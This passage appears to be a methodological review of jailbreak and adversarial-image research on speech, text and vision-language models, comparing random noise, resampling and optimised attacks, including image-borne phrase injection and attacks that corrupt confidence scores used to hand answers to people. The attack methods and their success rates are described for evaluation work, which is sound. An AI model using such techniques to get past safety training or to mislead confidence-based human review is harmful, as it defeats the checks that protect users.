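#### Noise against transferred attacks

On SpeechGPT, however, a public model whose gradients the attack did not use, Peri and colleagues found that transferred attacks were less effective than noise. Noise jailbroke the model on 20.3% of the recordings at 30 dB and 22.2% at 60 dB, while attacks transferred from the two S-FlanT5 models succeeded on 6.3% and 10.4%.

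However, the noise had three tries and each transferred attack apparently had one. If the tries were independent, a single try with noise would have succeeded about 7% to 8% of the time, which is between the two transfer results. If the noise succeeded on the same recordings in every try, the single-try rate would be 20% to 22%. The published totals are consistent with both cases.

The noise may not have caused the failures. The 30 dB noise was 32 times as large as the 60 dB noise, yet slightly fewer of the 158 recordings drew unsafe answers with it (32, against 35). Larger noise would be expected to cause more failures, so this result fits better with SpeechGPT sometimes giving an unsafe answer by chance.

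The rates cover only recordings that a model had answered safely at first, which makes the clean failure rate zero by definition and hides failures caused by repeated sampling alone. Suppose a model has an 8% chance of giving an unsafe answer each time it hears any recording. The chance is still 8% for recordings that pass the first try, so three more answers to each will include at least one unsafe answer in 22% of cases, even without noise.

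### Matching the number of tries

If each independent try has a 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 14% in three tries and 72% in 25. An evaluator who asks the clean question once and the noisy one 25 times could therefore see the measured failure rate rise from 5% to 72% even if the noise has no effect.

The right control is the clean input, sampled as many times as the noisy one, with the same temperature, judge and rule for counting failures. The evaluator has to measure the control's failure rate over repeated tries, because the single-try rate doesn't determine it. If 5% of requests always get a harmful answer and the rest never do, the rate is still 5% after 25 tries. Real requests fall between this case and one where every try has an independent 5% chance of failure.

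Another experiment by Peri and colleagues shows how much the number of tries can matter. They took perturbations optimised for some recordings and added them to others, counting a success if any of ten worked. On S-Mistral the rate was 8.2%, compared with 3.4% for three draws of 30 dB noise, and the paper describes the reused perturbations as slightly more successful than noise. With ten independent tries, noise would have reached 10.9% on S-Mistral, and it would have overtaken the reused perturbations on three of the four models.

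Under greedy decoding, repeating the clean input gives the same answer every time. Noisy inputs can still give different answers, so counting the best of 25 favours the noise. A better comparison is between the clean failure rate and the share of individual noisy answers that fail. If 5% of both clean and noisy answers are harmful, the noise has changed which requests fail without making the model less safe on average.

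#### Why a weak disturbance can be enough

A jailbreak test counts only whether the model complies, regardless of how far the score moves, so repeated random draws may be more useful there than they seemed in the linear example. In that example, for a 224 × 224 image, the best of 10,000 draws typically moved the score by 3.9 standard deviations, while a single gradient step moved it by about 310.

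If a request's score is 1.64 standard deviations below the threshold at which the model complies, noise succeeds in 5% of draws and at least once in 72% of sets of 25 draws. The gradient step also succeeds and overshoots the threshold by more than 300 standard deviations, but the success rate doesn't reflect that margin. If the score is 10 standard deviations below the threshold, noise will almost never succeed, but the gradient step still will. A high success rate for noise therefore suggests that many refusals are close to the threshold relative to the size of the noise.

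When answers are sampled, repeated attempts can get past a refusal even if the random changes don't affect the score. If a model has a 95% chance of beginning its answer with a refusal, about one answer in 20 will begin differently, and the chance of getting at least one such answer approaches 100% as the samples accumulate. An answer that begins by agreeing often continues that way, which is why the attack in *SpeechGuard* optimised for an affirmative opening.

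### Random changes to text

Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, tested random typing errors and inserted random characters on 17 open models from 2023 and 2024. The models received 450 harmful requests, with 25 randomly changed versions of each, and answered with greedy decoding. The largest gains in success rate over a single unchanged request were about 11 to 21 percentage points on the safety-trained Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2 models. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 34.9% without changes, and the random changes raised it by 2.7 to 9.3 points, depending on their type.

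These comparisons allow 25 attempts with random changes but only one with the unchanged request. Vega and colleagues therefore also sampled 25 answers to each unchanged request at two temperatures. Resampling alone raised the success rate, and adding random changes to the text mostly lowered it again. On Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3, however, deleting random characters produced a higher success rate than resampling alone. On most models, much of the gain from random changes under greedy decoding may therefore come from having 25 different answers.

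The paper suggests that companies could reduce the risk by not offering greedy decoding. This seems doubtful, since users who get sampled answers can repeat the question unchanged.

Judging errors also accumulate over repeated tries. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 22% chance of flagging at least one of 25 independent harmless answers. Vega and colleagues measured this effect by checking 1,220 sets of answers by hand. The false positive rate was 2.4% for single answers to unchanged requests and 19.7% for sets of 25 answers to requests with randomly replaced characters.

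They then required at least three flagged answers for this type of change, which lowered the false positive rate to 4.9% but missed more real failures. With a system prompt that encouraged safe answers, Llama 2 7B complied with 4.2% of the unchanged requests. Random replacements raised this by 11.6 percentage points when one flagged answer was enough and by 5.1 points under the stricter rule.

Random text was also a useful control for testing a defence. One of the tested models was a version of Zephyr 7B trained to resist strings that a gradient search had optimised and added to the end of a request. When the strings were random instead, it refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. It had apparently learned, in part, to refuse anything followed by gibberish, so the extra refusals of harmful requests don't by themselves show that its robustness generalises.

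### Noise inside the model

*SpeechGuard* added noise to recordings, and *Stochastic Monkeys* added it to written requests. Researchers with access to an open model can also add noise to the numbers the model computes from these inputs.

#### Average rates with noisy activations

In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and Scheutz (2025) added Gaussian noise to activations, the values passed between a model's layers. They ran 12 trials per condition on models from several families, including Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Yi. The noise raised the rate of harmful outputs by up to 27%.

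This is good evidence that the noise itself had an effect, because the rates are averaged over the trials instead of counting only the worst answer. But the researchers used trial runs to find noise levels that changed the rate while leaving the text readable. The result therefore shows that harmful noise levels exist for most of these models, but is weak evidence about the effect of a level chosen in advance. The automatic judge might also misclassify garbled text as harmful, although the researchers checked responses by hand.

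Unlike the other models, Qwen2.5-7B went straight from coherent refusals to incoherent or empty output as the noise increased. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that its refusals were more robust because reinforcement learning had rewarded it for harmless answers. That is plausible, but Qwen2.5 also had more than twice as much pre-training data as Qwen2, so comparing the two can't isolate the cause.

#### Repeated draws with noisy embeddings

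In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) added noise to embeddings, the vectors that represent the words of a request. They tested six small open models on 100 harmful requests and counted a jailbreak if any answer was unsafe. They also gave each model 20 tries at the unaltered requests, the control missing from *SpeechGuard*.

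| Model | Clean, 20 tries | Noise, 20 tries | Average tries to first jailbreak with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 93% | 9.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 100% | 1.7 |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 100% | 1.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 100% | 1.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 100% | 1.6 |

Noise could add at most 1 point on Mistral-7B and 3 on SmolLM3-3B, because repeating the request without noise already worked in nearly all cases. On Llama-3.1-8B, noise added 92 points with the same number of tries, so resampling can't explain the result. It took 1.8 tries on average, so a single draw often worked.

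Even this comparison slightly favors the noise condition. Dubey and colleagues tested several noise levels on a sample of harmful requests and chose the level that produced the most unsafe answers from each model. The clean condition has no setting to tune. Choosing the level on one set of requests and testing it on another would remove this advantage, though the advantage could hardly explain a difference of 92 points.

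The headline success rate of 100% on every model also depends on extra tries. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, seven requests needed more than 20 tries, and one needed 160. The fair comparison on this model is at 20 tries, even though the paper reports that more runs didn't help the competing attacks. With 20 tries, the noise reached 93%, slightly behind three of the five competing attacks, which reached between 94% and 96%.

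The noise was often very large. Its estimated L2 norm ranged from 6% to 240% of the norm of the request's embeddings, and was more than twice that norm on three models. The size of the noise may explain why it beat resampling here when random text changes mostly did not, since a misspelt request still consists of ordinary tokens. The results also don't carry over directly to noisy pictures, which change only the vectors at the image's positions, not those of the written request.

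#### A strong noise result is a safety finding

If noise does as much damage as an attack, the evaluator can't attribute the failures to an optimised pattern. But the model has still given harmful answers, and these failures are easier to cause than ones that require gradients. Anyone can make typing errors, even by accident, and anyone who downloads an open model can add noise to its embeddings.

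A filter that recognises optimised patterns would not help Mistral-7B, which gave an unsafe answer to 99 of 100 unaltered requests within 20 tries. Its refusals need to be more reliable. Dismissing the noise result as a failed control would miss this problem, and calling it an adversarial attack would point developers to the wrong defence.

### From selection to search

A noise test can answer different questions depending on how the evaluator uses the draws:

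- **One draw, or an average over many,** estimates what a typical disturbance does. The activation study used noise this way.
- **Many draws with the best result kept** estimate how often a persistent user would succeed. *SpeechGuard*, *Stochastic Monkeys* and the embedding study all counted failures this way.
- **Draws guided by earlier results** are a search, even if every pattern starts as random noise and nobody computes a gradient.

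Using the model's answers to select one of several random patterns is a weak form of optimisation, even if the patterns were generated independently of the model. To check whether the selected pattern is unusually effective, an evaluator can run it again with fresh samples. If each of 25 patterns has a 5% chance of producing a harmful answer, the one that succeeded will still have a 5% chance on the next run. Repeated success would show that the pattern exploits a real weakness.

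The search is much stronger when each result guides the next change. In *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, Guan, Jin and Wang (2026) compare the loss after adding a small random pattern to the image with the loss after adding its reverse, then move the image in the direction that looks better. This method requires the model's output probabilities to compute the loss, but not its gradients.

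Each step is in effect a choice between a coin-toss pattern and its opposite. In the linear example, 25,000 such choices, added together and scaled to the size of a single coin-toss pattern, would raise the score by about 120 standard deviations. That is nearly 40% of the effect of a gradient step and 30 times the effect of the best of 10,000 independent draws. The steps achieve more than selection because they add up many small gains, while selection keeps only one draw.

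#### Did the search do better than noise?

With 50,000 forward passes and no limit on the image, Guan and colleagues report success rates of 83% on InstructBLIP, 73% on LLaVA and 60% on MiniGPT-4, all VLMs from 2023. Their main results don't include a random-noise image. For MiniGPT-4, the toxicity tests by Wang, Zuo and colleagues provide a rough substitute, since both studies used nearly the same prompts and scoring service.

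| Image given to MiniGPT-4 | Any toxic answer | Identity attacks | Profanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8% | 2.7% | 25.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 30/255 | 44.1% | 3.6% | 31.2% |
| Guided search, budget 32/255 | 47.2% | 3.2% | 34.1% |
| PGD, budget 32/255 | 59.4% | 14.6% | 39.5% |

The searched image behaved much more like noise than like the PGD image. It increased profanity but hardly changed the rate of identity attacks, which PGD raised fivefold. The toxicity rate stayed at about 47% when the budget was increased from 16/255 to 64/255.

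The search showed little sign of progress. Guan and colleagues report that the loss fluctuated within a range instead of falling steadily. In one series of runs on MiniGPT-4, the toxicity rate was 39.7% after 5,000 iterations, 54.0% after 10,000, 36.0% after 30,000 and 47.2% after 40,000. The main result for the unlimited attack on this model is 54.1%, almost the same as the peak at 10,000. This result may therefore come from choosing the best of several stopping points, which would be another case of selection.

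The transfer results raise a similar doubt. LLaVA gave toxic answers 61.5% of the time with an image optimised on MiniGPT-4, 61.6% with one optimised on InstructBLIP and 61.4% with one optimised on LLaVA itself. Guan and colleagues interpret this as strong transfer, but Schaeffer and colleagues rarely found transfer between different models, and the image optimised on LLaVA should normally work somewhat better than the others. Perhaps any perturbed image has this effect on LLaVA, or perhaps something else changed between the clean and attacked runs.

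The clean baseline gives some reason to suspect the latter. In the separate test with 40 harmful instructions, the four clean rates for MiniGPT-4 match those of Qi and colleagues to the decimal, so they were probably copied. Qi and colleagues judged their answers by hand, while GPT-4o judged the answers to the searched images. Part of the difference between the clean and attacked rates may therefore come from the change of judge.

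To test whether following the loss helps, an evaluator could repeat the search but toss a coin to choose between each pattern and its reverse. Both searches would use the same number of steps and the same size limit, so any advantage of the real search would come from following the loss.

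## VisInject: a disrupted answer is different from an inserted one

An attacked image can spoil a model's answer without producing the text the attacker wanted. Liu and Lao (2026) scored these two outcomes separately in *VisInject*. Their attacked images changed 66.4% of answers, but content related to the attacker's chosen phrase appeared in only 0.756%. They didn't test a noise image, which is a serious gap for the first figure and a smaller one for the second.

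### The attack and the two scores

Liu and Lao chose seven target phrases, such as "visit www.example.com" and "tell me your card number". For each phrase, they optimised an abstract image on two, three or four open VLMs at once, so that the models would answer many different questions with the phrase. The AnyAttack network then turned this image into a perturbation with a budget of 16/255. Liu and Lao added the perturbation to three photographs and four pictures of text, such as a scanned bill and a screenshot of computer code.

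Each model answered 15 harmless questions about every picture, with and without the perturbation, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers. A program scored the similarity of the two answers in each pair from 0 to 1 and counted any score below 0.85 as disruption. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also rated the change as none, slight, substantial or complete.

The same judge rated insertion on four levels: "confirmed" if the phrase appears almost word for word, "partial" if something closely related appears (an account number instead of a card number), "weak" if only the theme appears, and "none" otherwise.

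| Model | Text changed | Substantial or complete change | Any insertion | Confirmed insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.91% | 0.09% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100.0% | 56.2% | 0.95% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.57% | 0% |
| BLIP-2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All pairs | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.76% | 0.03% |

Of the 50 insertions, 2 were confirmed, 17 partial and 31 weak. Liu and Lao describe disruption as roughly 90 times as common as insertion, but this compares the program's figure with the judge's. Using the judge's figures for both gives a ratio of 62.

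Liu and Lao argue that the success rates of 60% to 80% in earlier work on universal attacks mix disruption and insertion. Their data show that an attack can disrupt answers without inserting anything, but not that the earlier rates came from disruption, because many of those studies counted compliance with harmful requests. The low insertion rate may also be specific to this method. Liu and Lao suspect that AnyAttack loses most of the phrase when it converts the image, and they report no insertion rate for the original optimised images.

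### BLIP-2's score of zero

Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2 may resist the attack because it compresses each picture into 32 vectors, and that other models could copy this design as a defence. But they also mention that BLIP-2 repeats the question instead of answering it, on clean and attacked images alike. If its output doesn't depend on the picture, no perturbation can change it. Showing BLIP-2 a completely different photograph would test this. If the output stayed the same, the zero would not be evidence of robustness.

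BLIP-2 accounts for a third of all pairs. Of the remaining pairs, 99.5% had changed text, 70.0% had a change the judge rated as substantial or complete, and 1.13% contained an insertion.

It also distorts the comparison between groups of models. Disruption rose from 50.0% when Liu and Lao optimised on two models to 66.2% with three and 74.7% with four, and they attribute the rise to the larger groups. However, each group answered questions about its own images, and BLIP-2 was in every group, so its share of the answers fell from a half to a third and then a quarter. If BLIP-2's answers never changed and all the others did, the rates would be 50%, 66.7% and 75%. Group size therefore had no visible effect on the other models.

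### What noise can produce by chance

Suppose a model describes a clean photograph as "A brown dog runs across a field", and the attacker wants it to describe a bedside lamp. Given the attacked image, the model might produce a vague caption ("A blurred scene with patches of colour") or one that names the lamp ("A bedside lamp on a wooden table"). Both captions count as disruption, but only the second counts as insertion. As in any targeted test, random noise could make the caption vague but would almost never make it name the lamp.

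If noise disrupts a share D of captions, and a share q of the disrupted captions happen to name the target, the noise baseline for insertion is D · q. If q is one in 1,000, the baseline is at most 0.1%, even if noise disrupts every caption. An attack that inserts the target in 20% of cases therefore does something noise doesn't. A disruption rate of 99% is much harder to interpret, because noise alone could also disrupt 99% of captions.

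The insertion rates in *VisInject* are so low that chance matches could still matter. Both confirmed cases involve the web address and the code screenshot. Given the clean screenshot, Qwen2.5-VL-3B listed the Python modules in the code. Given an attacked version, it described what looked like a web browser and gave the address http://www.example.com, a standard placeholder. A model that mistakes the screenshot for a web page might produce that address without any attack, and a model that can't read a bill properly may well invent an account number.

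Testing noise images would measure these chance matches. The answers Liu and Lao already collected could also provide a control. For example, the judge found content related to the advertising phrase in 15 of the 945 answers (1.6%) to images optimised for it. The judge could look for the same content in answers to images optimised for the other six phrases. If it appeared in 1.6% of those too, optimising for the advertising phrase would have made no difference.

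Counting all levels, the insertion rate was almost the same for the four pictures of text (29 in 3,780 answers, or 0.77%) as for the three photographs (21 in 2,835, or 0.74%). These figures don't support Liu and Lao's other conclusion, that insertions cluster on screenshots and documents.

The disruption result lacks a control using noise of the same size. The reported signal-to-noise ratio of 25.2 dB implies that the perturbation has an RMS size of about 14 grey levels. Uniform noise within the same budget would be too weak, with an RMS size of about 9, but a randomly shuffled copy of the perturbation would match. A separate control, giving AnyAttack an ordinary photograph instead of the optimised image, would test whether optimising for a phrase contributed to the disruption.

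### Disruption and steering on four other models

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* reports both outcomes on 1,000 photographs. The disruptive attack pushed the vision encoder's output away from its output for the original photograph. The targeted attack pulled it towards the output for another photograph chosen at random. Each VLM then described the altered image in one sentence, and a small language model judged whether the description had changed or matched the target.

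The ranges in the table cover budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 on a 0–1 scale, or about 13, 26 and 51 grey levels.

| Model | Disruptive attack succeeded | Targeted attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7–97.7% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2–47.1% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.4–99.8% | 26.4–29.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0–97.1% | 1.6–2.0% |

The targeted results for the first three models are good evidence of optimisation even without a noise baseline. The disruption rates need the baseline, especially at 51 grey levels, where noise alone could spoil many descriptions.

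The disruptive attack started from a slightly noisy image, but the study didn't score that image separately. The noise was added only to avoid the zero gradient at the clean image, the problem noted above in Xu and colleagues' attacks. Its standard deviation is 0.000001, which is 50,000 times smaller than the smallest budget, and rounding would erase it. Scoring the image would show almost nothing about the effect of noise as large as the attack.

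Phi-3.5-Vision's targeted rate is low enough to need a baseline for accidental matches. If 12% of the photographs showed dogs, both photographs in a random pair would show dogs 1.4% of the time, and the judge might count those pairs as matches without any attack. The rate also didn't rise with the budget, so the targeted attack may have had no effect on this model, though the study treats the result as a sign of robustness. Comparing each attacked description with the target from a different pair would measure the rate of accidental matches.

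### Changing confidence while the answer stays the same

An attack can also succeed without disrupting the answer. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, PGD with a budget of 8/255 lowered the model's measured confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones, without changing a character of the answers themselves. Some systems use this confidence to decide whether to accept an answer or pass it to a person.

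The study measures the result with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is uninformative. The study tested seven confidence measures on four VLMs and three question sets. For each model and question set, the median AUROC across the seven measures was between 0.72 and 0.83 on clean images and at most 0.09 under attack.

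Noise contains no information about which answers are correct, so if it scrambled the confidence scores completely, AUROC would be about 0.5. A value near zero requires confidence to move in opposite directions for correct and wrong answers, which is evidence that the perturbation was optimised.

However, the attacker can also gain some control by choosing among random patterns. In the main test, the attack used labels showing which answers were correct and kept the most harmful image it found for each. Suppose the confidence scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal curves with the same spread and an AUROC of 0.78, which puts their averages 1.09 standard deviations apart. If one noise pattern typically shifts a score by 0.31 standard deviations, choosing the most harmful of 15 patterns for each image would lower AUROC to 0.5 without a gradient. Reaching 0.05 this way would require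 patterns that typically shift scores by about one standard deviation. An AUROC near zero is therefore much stronger evidence of a gradient's effect than one just below 0.5.

This matters for the version of the attack that used the model's confidence on clean inputs to guess which answers were correct. On the two measures tested, it lowered AUROC to between 0.26 and 0.46. The study's settings list 15 random draws with the same L∞ limit, which could show how much selection achieves, but its tables don't include the results.

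#### The random controls

The study does report results for a random perturbation with the same norm as a universal one, which is a single pattern optimised for use on every image. On Gemma 3 12B, the random perturbation lowered the AUROC of one measure by 0.017, while attacks tailored to each image lowered it by 0.433. The universal pattern did no better than the random one, so the larger drop depended on tailoring the attack to each image. However, the random control didn't have the same number of tries as the tailored attack, which could choose among its steps.

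A second control largely avoids that problem. The researchers took the direction in which the attack had moved the model's internal activations and added it to the activations for clean images. Confidence fell by 0.15 to 0.51, depending on the model. Adding a random direction of the same length changed confidence by between −0.12 and +0.04. The size of the shift in activations therefore can't explain the attack's effect.

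### Two answers to the same clean image

The confidence study also measured how much sampled answers to the same clean image vary. It used total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Two sets of answers sampled from the clean model were about 0.07 apart.

The researchers then limited how far the attack could change the probabilities of the next word. Under the looser of two limits, the distance between clean and attacked answers was 0.13 to 0.19 on three models and 0.056 on Gemma. The Gemma distance is no larger than the clean-against-clean figure, which comes from resampling alone, so it is not evidence of even a small disruption. The attack on Gemma still kept 83% to 93% of its effect on confidence.

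A judge model adds another source of variation. One clean caption may mention the dog and another the field, and the judge may call them different. Suppose an evaluator collects two clean captions, one noisy caption and one attacked caption for each of 200 photographs. The judge compares the last three with the first:

| Compared with the first clean caption | Judged different |
|---|---|
| Second clean caption | 60 (30%) |
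| Caption of the noisy image | 70 (35%) |
| Caption of the attacked image | 160 (80%) |

The evaluator might report that noise disrupts 35% of captions, but that is only 5 points above the ordinary variation, a difference that could easily be chance. The attack's disruption rate is 50 points above the ordinary variation and 45 points above the rate for noise.

The share of captions the attack disrupted is larger than those 50 points, because some of the disrupted captions would have differed anyway. If the judge flags every disrupted caption and 30% of the others, the earlier formula for judge errors gives a disrupted share of (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or 71%. The same calculation gives 7% for noise.

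#### When the model always gives the same answer

*VisInject* used greedy decoding, so rerunning the clean image wouldn't show how easily a trivial change to the picture alters the wording of the answer. The program's similarity score is sensitive to wording. For example, "a dog on grass" and "a dog on a lawn" score only 0.69, below the threshold of 0.85. On Qwen2-VL-2B, the program counted every answer as disrupted, while the judge rated the change as substantial or complete in 56.2%.

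An image with changes of one grey level is a better baseline under greedy decoding. The confidence study used such changes as a comparison for its limits on the next-word probabilities.

#### False insertions

The judge can also report insertions that aren't there. Liu and Lao checked DeepSeek's ratings against those of what they call a "human labeller", which was another model, Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek reported no insertions in the answers where Claude had found none, and Liu and Lao conclude that their insertion rates are, if anything, too low. But the check included only about 100 such answers, so DeepSeek could still wrongly report insertions in up to 3% of answers that have none, about four times the 0.756% insertion rate in the full test.

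The judge also knew the target phrase and which answer came from the attacked image. An evaluator could give the judge answers to a clean picture and to a copy changed by one grey level, with the second labelled as attacked. Any insertion the judge reported would be an error unless the answer matched the target by chance, and 50 such errors in 6,615 pairs would equal the total number of insertions reported in the study.
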